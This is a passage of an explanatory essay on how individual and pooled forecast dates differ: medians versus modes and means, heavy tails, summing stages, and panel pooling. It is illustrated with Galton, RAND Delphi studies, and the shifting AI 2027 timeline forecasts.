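# Pooling dated forecasts by median, and why the result can differ from a forecaster's own date

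## What a dated forecast says and how many become one date

A dated forecast is a prediction of when an event will happen, given as a single date or as probabilities for many dates. People make such forecasts about new technologies, wars, space missions and, increasingly, advanced artificial intelligence. When many people forecast the same event, whoever collects the forecasts usually combines them into one year, called the pooled date, most often by taking a median.

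Suppose a forecaster expects an event in about four years, and her group then publishes a median of ten years. Neither figure is a mistake. She hasn't changed her mind, and the organisers calculated the median correctly from a list that includes her answer. Looking at everything she believes about the date helps explain the difference, because "about four years" is only a small part of it.

### One forecaster's beliefs

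She does not know the date, so what she has is some probability for each stretch of the future. Here is an invented example.

| Period from now | Chance that the event happens in this period | Chance that it has happened by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 6% | 6% |
| Year 2 | 13% | 19% |
| Year 3 | 17% | 36% |
| Year 4 | 14% | 50% |
| Year 5 | 10% | 60% |
| Years 6–10 | 22% | 82% |
| Years 11–20 | 8% | 90% |
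| Later | 10% | 100% |

The right-hand column is her cumulative curve, which shows the probability she gives to the event having happened by each date. The curve starts at zero today and never falls. It passes 10% a few months into the second year, 50% at the end of the fourth and 90% only after twenty years. If she thought the event might never happen, the curve would level off below 100%. The middle column shows the probability she gives to the event happening in each period separately, so either column can be calculated from the other by adding or subtracting.

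Her median date is the date by which she thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened, here four years from now. Her modal year is the single year she thinks most likely, here the third, although she gives it only 17%. Her mean date is the average of the possible dates, weighted by probability, and it depends heavily on the last row of the table. If that tenth of her probability lies forty years away on average, her mean is a little over eight years. If it lies a hundred years away on average, her mean is over fourteen. If any of it belongs to "never", she has no finite mean. Her median is four years in all of these cases.

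Her distribution is right-skewed, meaning it stretches towards later dates. Her 10% date is less than three years before her median, while her 90% date is sixteen years after it. Most forecasts of waiting times share this shape because the event cannot happen before today, but setbacks can delay it without limit. With right skew, the mode usually comes first, then the median, then the mean, though von Hippel (2005) showed several exceptions. For example, a forecaster who sees one narrow window of opportunity far in the future could have a modal year later than both her median and her mean.

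A forecast has a heavy tail when the probability of very late dates falls so slowly that those dates dominate the mean or leave no finite mean at all. The US standards agency NIST gives an example using 10,000 random numbers from the Cauchy distribution, a symmetric curve with very heavy tails on both sides. The sample's median was -0.016, close to the curve's centre at zero, but a few enormous values pulled its mean up to 3.70, above the vast majority of the numbers. The mean of a larger Cauchy sample is just as erratic.

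Real forecasts can be at least this lopsided. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, reproduces a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo held in early 2026. Kokotajlo is one of the authors of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the near future of AI, and the event in question was AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His modal year was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, his 10% date 2027, and his 90% date somewhere beyond 2050. (His project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) has since made its timelines slightly shorter.)

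Ord also divides the same beliefs by US presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. Kokotajlo's most likely year falls in the current term, but his most likely term is the next one. This happens because a mode always depends on the length of the periods being compared, which is one reason to be wary of the phrase "most likely".

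### From beliefs to a headline

Before a belief like this reaches a newspaper, someone words a question, the forecaster answers it, an analyst reduces the answer to a number or a curve and pools it with other people's, and someone reports the result. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) gives an unusually full record of these steps. Gordon and Helmer worked with the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and put questions about the next fifty years to six panels of experts through several rounds of anonymous questionnaires.

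An expert's date applies to the event as the question words it, which may not be the event the expert had in mind. Gordon and Helmer asked one panel when a machine would comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150, and the median answer was 1995. In the next round they added a parenthesis explaining that "comprehend" meant only the ability to respond to printed questions, and the median became 1990. The upper quartile, the date after which a quarter of the answers fell, moved from 2025 to 2000. The median for an item about personality-changing drugs moved from 2050 to 2000 to 1983 over three rounds of rewording. The experts had also seen summaries of each other's views, and some had dropped out or joined between rounds, so the wording does not account for all of the change. Gordon and Helmer declined to say what had moved the medians.

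The forecaster then has to fit the answer to a questionnaire, which rarely has room for reasons or for conditions such as "unless there is a war". On the RAND form for scientific breakthroughs, one box covered everything later than 2013, so an expert who expected an invention in 2020 and one who expected it in 2300 could give the same answer.

Gordon and Helmer then reduced each expert's probabilities to a single year, the one by which the expert gave the event an even chance of having happened. An expert who was nearly sure the event would happen within a year of 1975 now looks the same as one who thought it equally likely to happen around 1975 or not for centuries.

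A pooled median doesn't show how far apart the experts' dates are. The panel's median for reliable weather forecasts was 1975, with quartiles of 1972 and 1988, which is fairly close agreement. The science panel's median for a direct electromechanical link between brain and computer was 2020, but its upper quartile was "never", so about a quarter of these experts gave the link less than an even chance of ever existing. On most questions the experts' dates were skewed toward later years, as our forecaster's own distribution is. On average the median lay only a third of the way from the lower quartile to the upper one. For an event with a median of 2000, that meant quartiles of roughly 1988 and 2024. This skew is in the differences between experts, in addition to any skew within each expert's own distribution.

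The analysts in the RAND study therefore took a median twice. They took the median of each expert's own forecast to get that expert's date, and then the median of those dates to get the pooled date.

Reports of a forecast often omit whether its date is a median or a mode. The year in the title of *AI 2027* was Kokotajlo's modal year when the scenario appeared, and his median was already 2028. Eli Lifland, a co-author, recalled in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the team had tried to write down what it thought most likely, and granted that one could debate whether this meant the median or the mode. Many readers took 2027 as a flat prediction. When the team published new forecasts, several newspapers got them wrong, and the team's organization, the AI Futures Project, replied in January 2026 with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since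 AI 2027*. Four newspapers had presented the default forecast on the project's website as Kokotajlo's when it used Lifland's settings. The project also corrected a comparison involving Kokotajlo's new median, but conceded that it had not displayed its new mode or its old medians very prominently. Even a correctly labelled median can mislead. Ord thinks almost everyone would take "4 years" to mean something like three to five years, and would feel entitled to complain once the named year had passed.

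There are four ways, then, in which our forecaster's four years and her group's ten can both be right:

- The two figures may be different summaries of similar beliefs, since someone whose most likely year is four years away can easily have a median of ten.
- The organisers may have pooled the answers by a rule that gives ten years where another reasonable rule, applied to the same answers, would give seven.
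- She and the group may have had different events in mind, such as the first working prototype and its general use.
- She may simply disagree with most of the others about how soon the event will come.

Published forecasts often mix several of these. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". Ord compares this with the view of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. These dates are eighteen years apart but not directly comparable, because Amodei gave something like a mode and Erdil a median, and they were forecasting different events. Remote work could stay partly human for years after a machine that could do it arrives. The two probably still disagree to some extent, because Amodei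 also said a month later that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly exist by 2030, but their two dates don't show how much of the gap is due to disagreement. Ord suspects that a substantial part of the wider argument over AI dates comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions.

### How the median became the usual choice

The habit of summing up a crowd by its middle answer goes back to the statistician Francis Galton. His short letter "One Vote, One Value", published in February 1907, dealt with juries that must fix damages and committees that must settle on a sum of money, according to Karl Pearson's *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*. Each member's figure should have equal authority. Galton rejected the average because it gives "cranks" a voting power "in proportion to their crankiness", a phrase Pearson quotes in the chapter *Statistical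 Investigations*. A juror who wants absurdly high damages raises the average by naming an even more absurd sum, but this does not move the middle figure. More than half the jury will call anything above the middle figure too much, and more than half will call anything below it too little.

A week later Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, tested the idea on data. Visitors to a cattle show in Plymouth had each paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed. From 787 legible cards, Galton reported a median of 1,207 pounds against a true weight of 1,198, an error of less than 1%. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked the worksheets and corrected both numbers, the median to 1,208 and the true weight to 1,197.

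A reader named Hooker wrote in to ask about the mean. Galton calculated it as 1,197 pounds, which is exactly what the ox weighed according to Wallis's corrected figure. So the mean was more accurate than the median in the founding example of crowd forecasting. In his reply, *Ballot box* (1907), Galton explained that he had meant to show what verdict a vote must give, and that the relative merits of medians and means were a separate matter. He added that the median has a practical advantage, because removing any single answer shifts it by only half a place in the ranking but can shift the mean of a small group a great deal.

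Later retellings lost the distinction. James Surowiecki's *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004) gave the mean as the crowd's guess. The economists David Levy and Sandra Peart called that account false, but apologised when Surowiecki pointed them to Galton's reply. Overcoming Bias' *Author Misreads Expert Re Crowds?* records the exchange. Levy and Peart still maintained, fairly it seems, that Galton reported the mean because a reader asked about it and only ever defended the median.

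Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, restate Galton's argument in modern terms. With an odd number of people, the median is the only value that one majority considers not too high and another majority considers not too low. They add that a median requires only that the answers can be put in order, whereas an average requires a meaningful scale. This is useful for dates because "never" can be ranked after every year but can't be averaged with 2040.

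The argument does not settle which date a forecaster should submit. Galton's visitors each wrote down one weight, but a forecaster with a whole cumulative curve first has to pick a date from it. If everyone submits a median date, the pooled date is the one by which half the group thinks the event is more likely than not to have happened. The pooled date does not have this meaning if some forecasters submit modal years.

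RAND's researchers adopted the median for practical reasons. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, called it the most useful index they had tried for pooling numerical estimates, including the dates of new technologies. He also noted that the median is always at least as close to the truth as half the group's answers. If the truth lies above the median, every answer below the median is further away, and vice versa. The mean lacks even this modest guarantee, because one extreme answer can pull it further from the truth than most of the group's answers.

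Forecasting websites still use the median. Metaculus, one of the best known, bases its community prediction on the median of its users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones, and describes the result as fairly insensitive to outliers. On a question about a date, users enter a whole distribution, and can put some of their probability beyond the last date on the chart if the question allows it. The site then shows the community's curve with its median and quartiles. In the forum thread *Metaculus and medians*, one user complained that the median hides the upper tails, and with them the few forecasters who expect something extreme, which matters a good deal for a question about the size of an epidemic. Another replied that an expected value would be silly on a question like the arrival date of weakly general AI, where a few per cent probability on the distant future could move the mean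 by decades.

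## Why one forecaster's most likely year, median and mean differ

A forecaster who must give one date can choose her most likely year, her median or her mean, and these can be more than a decade apart. The gaps depend mostly on how unsure she is. We can calculate them using the lognormal distribution, a standard curve for waiting times.

### A median of ten years

A waiting time is lognormal if its logarithm follows the familiar bell curve. This suits a forecaster who is unsure by some factor, and not by some fixed number of years. She thinks the wait is as likely to be more than double her median as less than half of it. Two numbers fix the curve: the median m, and the spread s, which is the standard deviation of the logarithm. If exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and Φ(x) means the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then:

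- mode = m·exp(−s²)
- mean = m·exp(s²/2)
- chance that the event has happened by the mode = Φ(−s)

With a median of ten years and a spread of 1, her mode is 3.7 years and her mean is 16.5 years. She gives the event an 84% chance of happening after her mode, the time she considers most likely.

The peak comes early because a doubling of the wait covers fewer years when the wait is short. The forecaster gives a probability of about 26% to a wait of five to ten years and the same to a wait of ten to twenty. The first range has five years and the second has ten, so an average year in the first gets twice as much probability. Each earlier range is half as long as the one after it, so the average probability per year keeps rising toward shorter waits until a range has less than half the probability of the next one.

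The height of the curve at time t is proportional to (1/t)·exp(−(ln t − ln m)²/2s²), where ln is the natural logarithm and the factor 1/t comes from converting the logarithmic scale to ordinary time. The curve peaks at the most likely time, where ln t = ln m − s². On the logarithmic scale, that point is s standard deviations below the median, so the chance of the event by then is Φ(−s).

Her mean is later than her median because an average counts the full distance to each date, and her late dates are further from the median than her early ones. Her 10% date is 2.8 years away, about seven years before her median, while her 90% date is 36 years away, 26 years after it.

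Here are three forecasters with the same median and different spreads:

| Spread s | Mode | Chance by the mode | Median | Mean | 10% and 90% dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.8 years | 31% | 10 years | 11.3 years | 5.3 and 19 years |
| 1 | 3.7 years | 16% | 10 years | 16.5 years | 2.8 and 36 years |
| 1.5 | 1.1 years | 7% | 10 years | 30.8 years | 1.5 and 68 years |

All three forecasters would answer "ten years" if asked for their median. If asked for the most likely year, they would seem to disagree badly, and the one who knows least would give the earliest year. An early most likely year can therefore come from ignorance as well as from good reasons to expect the event soon. Their means would fall in the opposite order, with the least informed forecaster's mean the latest.

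### When the mean disappears

A lognormal distribution has a finite mean however wide it is, but the Pareto distribution, which economists often use to model large fortunes, can have an infinite one. Under a Pareto distribution, the chance that the wait exceeds t is (t₀/t)^a for any t above the minimum wait t₀. The median is t₀·2^(1/a). The mean is a·t₀/(a − 1) if the exponent a is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

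If the median stays at ten years while the exponent a falls, the mean rises from 14 years at a = 2 to 19 years at a = 1.5 and 59 years at a = 1.1, and it is infinite at a = 1. At a = 1, t₀ is five years, and the forecaster gives a 5% chance to a wait of over a century and 0.5% to one of over a millennium. Each tenfold range of waits is a tenth as likely as the one before, but its waits are ten times as long. Each range therefore adds the same 11.5 years to the mean, and there are infinitely many ranges. The lognormal forecaster with a spread of 1 gives about a 1% chance to a wait of over a century and two in a million to one of over a millennium.

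The chance of a wait beyond thirty years is 17% at a = 1 and 15% at a = 1.1. I doubt that anyone's beliefs about a new technology are precise enough to choose between these exponents by introspection. Yet the mean wait is 59 years at a = 1.1, while at a = 1 there is no finite mean.

Even without a Pareto curve, a forecaster has no finite mean if she thinks the event might never happen. Koby Lewis describes this problem in *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* (2026), a short post on the forum LessWrong about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. Lewis had first assumed that a "two-year timeline" meant the mean, but AGI might never arrive, because another catastrophe might come first or governments might ban it indefinitely. Any nonzero probability of "never" makes the mean infinite if "never" counts as an infinitely late date,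 and undefined if it counts as no date.

Replacing "never" with some very late date doesn't help much, because the mean then depends mostly on the date chosen. Suppose our forecaster gives a 20% chance to "never" and otherwise keeps her lognormal curve with a median of ten years and a spread of 1. Her mean is 213 years if she enters "never" as 1,000 years, and just over 2,000 years if she enters it as 10,000.

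Her median moves much less. She now gives the event only an 80% chance of ever happening, so her overall probability reaches 50% where her original curve reaches 62.5%, at 13.8 years. A 10% chance of "never" would have moved the median to 11.5 years, and a 40% chance to 26. With a 50% chance, she would have no median date. Her mode stays the same because allowing for "never" lowers the probability of every year by the same proportion, but her chance of the event by the modal date falls from 16% to 13%.

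Lewis considered keeping the mean but averaging only over the cases in which AGI arrives. For our forecaster this conditional mean is 16.5 years. It would still be 16.5 years if she gave "never" a 90% chance, so on its own it could badly mislead. Lewis guessed that most people use the median, as forecasting sites and surveys usually do when they define their terms, and suggested mentioning any sizeable chance of "never" next to the number. Someone replied that they usually think in terms of the mode, or most likely year, which makes their timelines look shorter. With a 20% chance of "never", two people with the same beliefs could say "about four years" and "about fourteen years" because one gives the mode and the other the median.

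### Medians of successive stages do not add up

Forecasters often break a distant event into stages, for example a working prototype and then a version good enough for general use. Suppose there are two stages, one after the other, whose lengths are independent, each with a median of five years and a spread of 1. The median for the whole is about 12.2 years, which is more than the ten years you get by adding the two medians, and the chance of finishing within ten years is only 39%.

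Each stage is equally likely to take more or less than five years. A quarter of the time both take less, so the total is under ten years, and another quarter of the time both take more, so the total is over ten. In the remaining half, one stage is quick and the other is slow. The quick stage can finish at most five years early, while the slow one can finish any number of years late. The total is under ten years in fewer than three in ten of these mixed cases.

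| | One stage | Sum of the two stages' figures | True figure for the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 1.8 years | 3.7 years | 7.0 years |
| Median | 5 years | 10 years | 12.2 years |
| Mean | 8.2 years | 16.5 years | 16.5 years |

The mean total time for several stages is the sum of their means, but medians and most likely values generally don't add up this way. The error from adding medians grows with the number of stages. Ten independent stages with a median of one year each can have a median total of about fifteen years, rather than ten. The error disappears if the stages' lengths rise and fall together, so that whatever doubles the first also doubles the second.

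Lifland, of *AI 2027*, made a small calculation of this kind in April 2025. Lifland started with a median of 2030 for an AI that could outdo the best human coders and added a year to get a median of 2031 for AGI, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. If both waits were independent and had a spread of 1, the correct median would be roughly nine months later than that sum. Independence is doubtful, though, because whatever shortens the first wait would probably shorten the second, and an error of this size is tolerable for a forecaster who works in whole years.

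The same problem affects formal forecasting models, which calculate a date from uncertain inputs, called parameters, such as how quickly a trend doubles. Modellers commonly get a single date from such a model in one of two ways. They can set every parameter to its median and run the model once. Or they can use a Monte Carlo simulation, running the model thousands of times, drawing every parameter at random from its own distribution each time, and take the median of the resulting dates. For the two stages above, the single run gives ten years and the simulation gives 12.2. *Clarifying* gives both kinds of figure for its authors' models, with a warning that they sometimes differ significantly.

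A forecaster's most likely year, median and mean need not differ. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* includes a model simple enough to run by hand. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady pace. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2026 that uplift was 2, that the doubling took five months, and that uplift would be 20 when AI could do all the coding. Uplift minus one would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. If the doubling time were the only uncertain input, a simulation would have the same median date, because a longer doubling time always means a later date, so the median doubling time gives the median date.

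A single run of a model with every input at its median can give a different date from the median of many simulated runs. This can happen when several uncertain inputs combine, especially by addition, or when one of them is a yes-or-no matter. Suppose a modeller gives a 40% chance to an obstacle that would delay the result by twenty years. The single run leaves the obstacle out, since it is more likely absent than present, but four in ten of the simulated runs include it.

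### The dates in AI 2027

Public discussion of *AI 2027* has involved nearly all of these confusions. Kokotajlo's median year for AGI had been 2027 since late 2022, and it was still 2027 when work on the first draft began in January 2024. In February 2025, two months before publication, he moved it to 2028, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing, based on the gaps between AI benchmarks and real work.

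Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario, explained in its launch post on Astral Codex Ten that it kept the year 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and changing it would have been annoying. The post is titled *Introducing AI 2027* and subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Lifland similarly told AXRP that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. Alexander added that the other authors had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s.

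Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that things had about a one in five chance of going at least that fast. A story set at the mode of a lognormal curve would have this property if the spread were about 0.84, which is a fairly ordinary amount of uncertainty for a technology that does not exist yet.

The two authors' medians for AGI then moved as follows, with the last row calculated from the size of the change they announced:

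| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft begun | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The forecast dates would have slipped a little in 2025 even without bad news. Suppose a forecaster starts with a median of ten years and a spread of 1. If five years pass and she learns only that the event has not happened, her median should move to 13.6 years from her starting point. The effect is small over a few months, however, and the authors also had new evidence and a new model.

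That model, the AI Futures Model, came out in December 2025 with an interactive website. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) carried the line "Leading AI Doomsayer Rethinks the Timeline for Humanity's End". TechCentral.ie reported that Kokotajlo and colleagues now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, which pushed superintelligence back to 2034. A reader would conclude that Kokotajlo had moved the date back about seven years.

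He had not. *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* had mistaken Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's view. According to *Clarifying*, all four compared Kokotajlo's old modal year with a single run of the new model at Lifland's median settings. This set a mode against medians, and one forecaster against another who expected AGI about four years later. It also treated the model's output as a forecaster's belief, although both men adjust that output by judgement. TechCentral.ie's dates seem to come from the same comparison. *The Washington Post* also compared Kokotajlo's old mode with new medians he had posted himself. Both figures were his, but his median had already been a year later than his mode when the scenario came out, so that year was not a change in his forecast.

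Comparing the same statistic at both dates gives much smaller changes. Kokotajlo's most likely year moved from 2027 to 2028 between publication and early 2026, and his median moved by about two and a half years.

The website identified the settings as Lifland's in a corner of the page, but few readers check whose parameters they are looking at, so the papers had some excuse. The project has since made Kokotajlo's settings the default. It also wrote to each publication it had criticised, and one replied, denying that its article contained any mistake.

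### The shape of Kokotajlo's forecast

Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast, with its mode in 2028 and its median in 2030, is more skewed toward late dates than a lognormal curve. Ord's essay for Forethought gives the forecast as a 10% chance within one year, a median of four years and a 10% chance of more than 25 years. On a lognormal curve, if the 10% date is a quarter of the median, the 90% date is four times the median, which here would be sixteen years. Ord's own forecast for AI that transforms the world is also more skewed than a lognormal curve. Its median is 2038, about twelve years away, and its 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. A lognormal curve with the same median and lower end would put the upper end at about fifty years.

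A small chance of "never" could produce such a tail. A lognormal curve with 7% set aside for "never" can match all three of Kokotajlo's dates, but its peak would come well before 2028, so this can't fully explain his forecast. Perhaps he was also allowing for a long stall in AI progress, which would look much like "never" in the first few decades of a forecast. In either case, his mean would be of little use.

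AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved the dates earlier. Its main milestone was the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. Kokotajlo's median for this went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything moved about a year and a half earlier. Both had raised their estimates of how fast AI was improving at long coding tasks. Kokotajlo had also cut his estimate of the length of task an AI must handle to replace the engineers, from three years of human work to one.

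The August update moved the forecasts slightly earlier again, but it also changed the question. Its forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The earlier forecasts were ambiguous on this point, and the authors admitted that some of them had answered one version of the question and some the other. Part of the difference between an April median and an August median may therefore come from the changed question.

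A much larger change came in November. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused most of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put the acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed progress much. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030.

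The subtitle of the scenario's launch post was hedged, but the November update is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Its forecasts are less certain than that title. Individual forecasts put the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, so some forecasters' medians for that milestone fall before the end of 2027 and others' fall later. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought the change was in the right direction but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz also worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than as only a possibility.

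### Was the modal year a fair choice?

Some readers had objected to the scenario's date long before this. In an online discussion, one asked why the team had chosen 2027 when Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. This critic thought 2029 or 2030 would have been the natural choice, and that using the most likely year felt slightly disingenuous. The critic also worried that if 2027 passed quietly, many people would decide the team had been wrong all along and miss the point of the story. Ord has the same fear, and Forethought's essay predicts that some of this will happen because so many outlets reported the scenario as a precise prediction.

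Lifland replied that using a forecaster's most likely year was fine as long as it fell roughly between their 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors were open about what it was. The date followed Kokotajlo's view because the scenario was meant to be his, and giving one person the final say seemed better than deciding by committee. Lifland conceded that pushing for a date between the two authors' views would probably have been reasonable.

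The percentile rule is stricter than it sounds. On a lognormal curve, the mode is above the 15th percentile only if the spread is less than about 1.04. Our forecaster with a spread of 1 barely passes, and one with a spread of 1.5, whose mode is at the 7th percentile, fails. Kokotajlo's own forecast passed comfortably in early 2026, with 27% of its probability falling by the modal year. The project did less well on the rule's other half, openness, because it had given its old medians little prominence.

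Others in the discussion gave different defences of the date. One compared the scenario to a project plan. Someone might expect a project to take six months but describe only four months of steps when asked to go through it in order, because the other two months are a buffer for expected and unexpected delays. A reader who wants to check the reasoning is better off with the four-month version. Another defence was that people should hear about a serious danger that could come early, even if the chance is below 50%. The critic answered that a story without delays is one in which things go faster than expected, and I think that is right. The four-month version is useful for finding mistakes in the steps, but its end date is a poor estimate of when the work will be finished.

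If a writer builds such a story by choosing the most likely next event at each point and giving every step its most likely length, the final date will usually be too early, even as an estimate of the most likely date. For example, each of the two five-year stages has a most likely length of 1.8 years, so the story would end after 3.7 years. But the most likely total is 7 years, and the chance that both stages finish within 3.7 years is about 5%.

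Lifland answered that the team had not arrived at 2027 this way, and that 2027 was close to the single most likely year for a superhuman coder to arrive, judged as a whole. For most other events in the story, Lifland thought that "the most likely outcome" was not well defined, because it depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. If the author lists hundreds of specific wrong goals that a badly trained AI might have, "does what its makers wanted" may be the most likely single entry, even if the wrong goals are more likely in total. The team therefore first decided whether the AI in the story would be misaligned, then chose a specific wrong goal, knowing that this exact goal was improbable.

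Lifland gave AXRP another example of how the step-by-step method goes wrong. Suppose each month has a 3% chance of some extraordinary event. An author who always writes down the most likely outcome will never include one, even though the chance of at least one is about 52% over two years and 84% over five. Lifland thought the team had probably included too few such surprises, but he also saw why an author might leave them out, because any particular surprise is very unlikely and critics would use it against the whole story.

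## What the median of a list of dates keeps and discards

Once every forecaster has given a single date, whoever pools the dates still has to choose which average to use. Suppose five forecasters have median dates that are 4, 6, 10, 25 and 60 years away. The median of these medians is 10 years, with two dates earlier and two later. The arithmetic mean is 21 years, and the geometric mean, the fifth root of the product of the five numbers, is 12.9 years.

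These averages react very differently if the last forecaster changes her mind:

| Last answer | Median | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 10 years | 12.9 years | 21 years |
| 600 years | 10 years | 20.5 years | 129 years |
| Never | 10 years | none | none |

Her move from 60 to 600 years adds 108 years to the arithmetic mean and multiplies the geometric mean by the fifth root of ten, about 1.6. Once she answers "never", neither mean is finite, but the median stays the same.

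### Why extreme answers have so little effect

The median is the date with the smallest total distance to the answers. At the median of 10 years, the distances to the five answers are 6, 4, 0, 15 and 50, which add up to 75. A date one year later is closer to two answers but further from the other three, so the total rises to 76. A date one year earlier also gives 76. The median depends only on how many answers fall on each side of it. If the last answer is 600 instead of 60, the totals for 9, 10 and 11 years all rise by 540, and 10 years still has the smallest total.

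The arithmetic mean instead minimises the sum of the squared distances to the answers. Each answer pulls on the mean in proportion to its distance, so an answer fifty years away pulls ten times as hard as one five years away.

Two of the five forecasters could say "never" without changing the median, but if three did, the median would be "never". Statisticians call the median robust because nearly half the answers in a list can be arbitrarily extreme without making the median extreme. A single extreme answer can do that to the mean. According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, some AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave dates hundreds of years away. A few answers like that can dominate a mean.

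One forecaster can still move the median by crossing the middle of the list. If the person who said 4 years now says 30, the median rises from 10 years to 25. If instead the person who said 60 now says 5, it falls from 10 to 6. No change by a single forecaster can move it outside the range of 6 to 25 years.

### What the list no longer shows

Suppose new evidence leads the two most sceptical forecasters to more than halve their estimates, from 25 years to 12 and from 60 to 15. The arithmetic mean falls from 21 years to 9.4 and the geometric mean from 12.9 to 8.5, but the median stays at 10, so someone who follows only the pooled date would not know that any forecast had changed.

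As in the RAND study, the list also omits how sure each forecaster is. The median forecaster enters "10 years" whether her 80% range runs from nine to eleven years or from two to seventy. Pooling the forecasters' whole distributions would keep this information.

The median also takes no account of how much each forecaster knows. An engineer building the technology and a visitor who has read one article about it each get one place in the ranking. Galton wanted this equality for juries, but it is harder to justify for a forecast, which is meant to be accurate. However, unequal weights help only if the organisers can tell which forecasters are better.

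### Two camps and small panels

The median is stable when the answers near the middle are close together. Suppose five people say 2030, five say 2055 and one says 2040. The median is 2040, but ten of the eleven people gave dates at least ten years away from it.

| Change to the panel | Median | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2040 | 2042 |
| The person in the middle switches to 2030 | 2030 | 2041 |
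| The person in the middle switches to 2055 | 2055 | 2044 |
| A late forecaster replaces an early one | 2055 | 2045 |

The person in the middle can move the pooled date ten years earlier or fifteen years later by changing their forecast, while the mean hardly changes. In the last row, the person in the middle leaves and nobody else changes their forecast. Any date from 2030 to 2055 then has the same total distance to the remaining forecasts. By convention, the median is the midpoint of that range, mid-2042, which nobody on the panel forecast.

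Even a large random panel can have a different median from the profession it is drawn from. Suppose 55% of a profession say 2030 and 45% say 2055, so the profession's median is 2030. A random panel of eleven would have a median of 2055 about 37% of the time, and a panel of 101 about 16% of the time.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a panel of eleven people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe and eleven who were sceptical. Participants were asked by what year, if ever, they expected to agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

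The organisers reported the two camps' dates separately, which seems right. A median of all 22 answers would lie halfway between the eleventh and twelfth, and if the camps did not overlap, these would be the latest date in the concerned camp and the earliest among the sceptics. Two extra recruits on either side would have moved the median into that side's range, so the result would have depended on the decision to invite equal numbers. The camps were close on at least one other question, as both gave a chance of about 90% that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100.

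Even without two camps, chance has a large effect on the median of a small panel. Suppose the median dates of a large population of forecasters follow a lognormal curve, with a median of ten years and a standard deviation of 1 in the natural logarithm. The median of five forecasters picked at random will fall between 5 and 20 years about four times in five. With a hundred forecasters, the range is 8.5 to 11.7 years. Under these assumptions the geometric mean is more precise, and about 64 forecasters would give as precise a result as the median of a hundred. However, the geometric mean has no finite value if any of them answer "never".

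Samotsvety (2023), a group of forecasters with a strong record on short-term questions, published eight members' estimates of when an AI would be able to pass for a well-informed human under determined questioning. Each member gave a median date, and in order these were 2034, 2035, 2037, 2037, 2039, 2039, 2050 and 2060. The group's published average was 2041, which is later than six of the eight dates. The median is 2038. Without the two latest dates, both the mean and the median would be 2037, so including them moves the mean four years later and the median one year later.

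The group also asked each member for the year by which they were 90% confident that AGI would have arrived. Two had no such year, because they thought other catastrophes left AGI with less than a 90% chance of ever arriving. The published mean of 2164 covers only the other six, whose median is 2160. If the two missing answers are counted as later than any year, the median becomes 2225. Those answers came from the two forecasters with the earliest median dates, so people who expect an event soon are not always the most confident that it will happen.

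Samotsvety also gave a 95% range for this 90% date, from 2008 to 2320, which starts fifteen years before the panel met. The group calculated the range as the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, which works for a symmetric bell curve but not for dates as lopsided as these.

### When the panel changes

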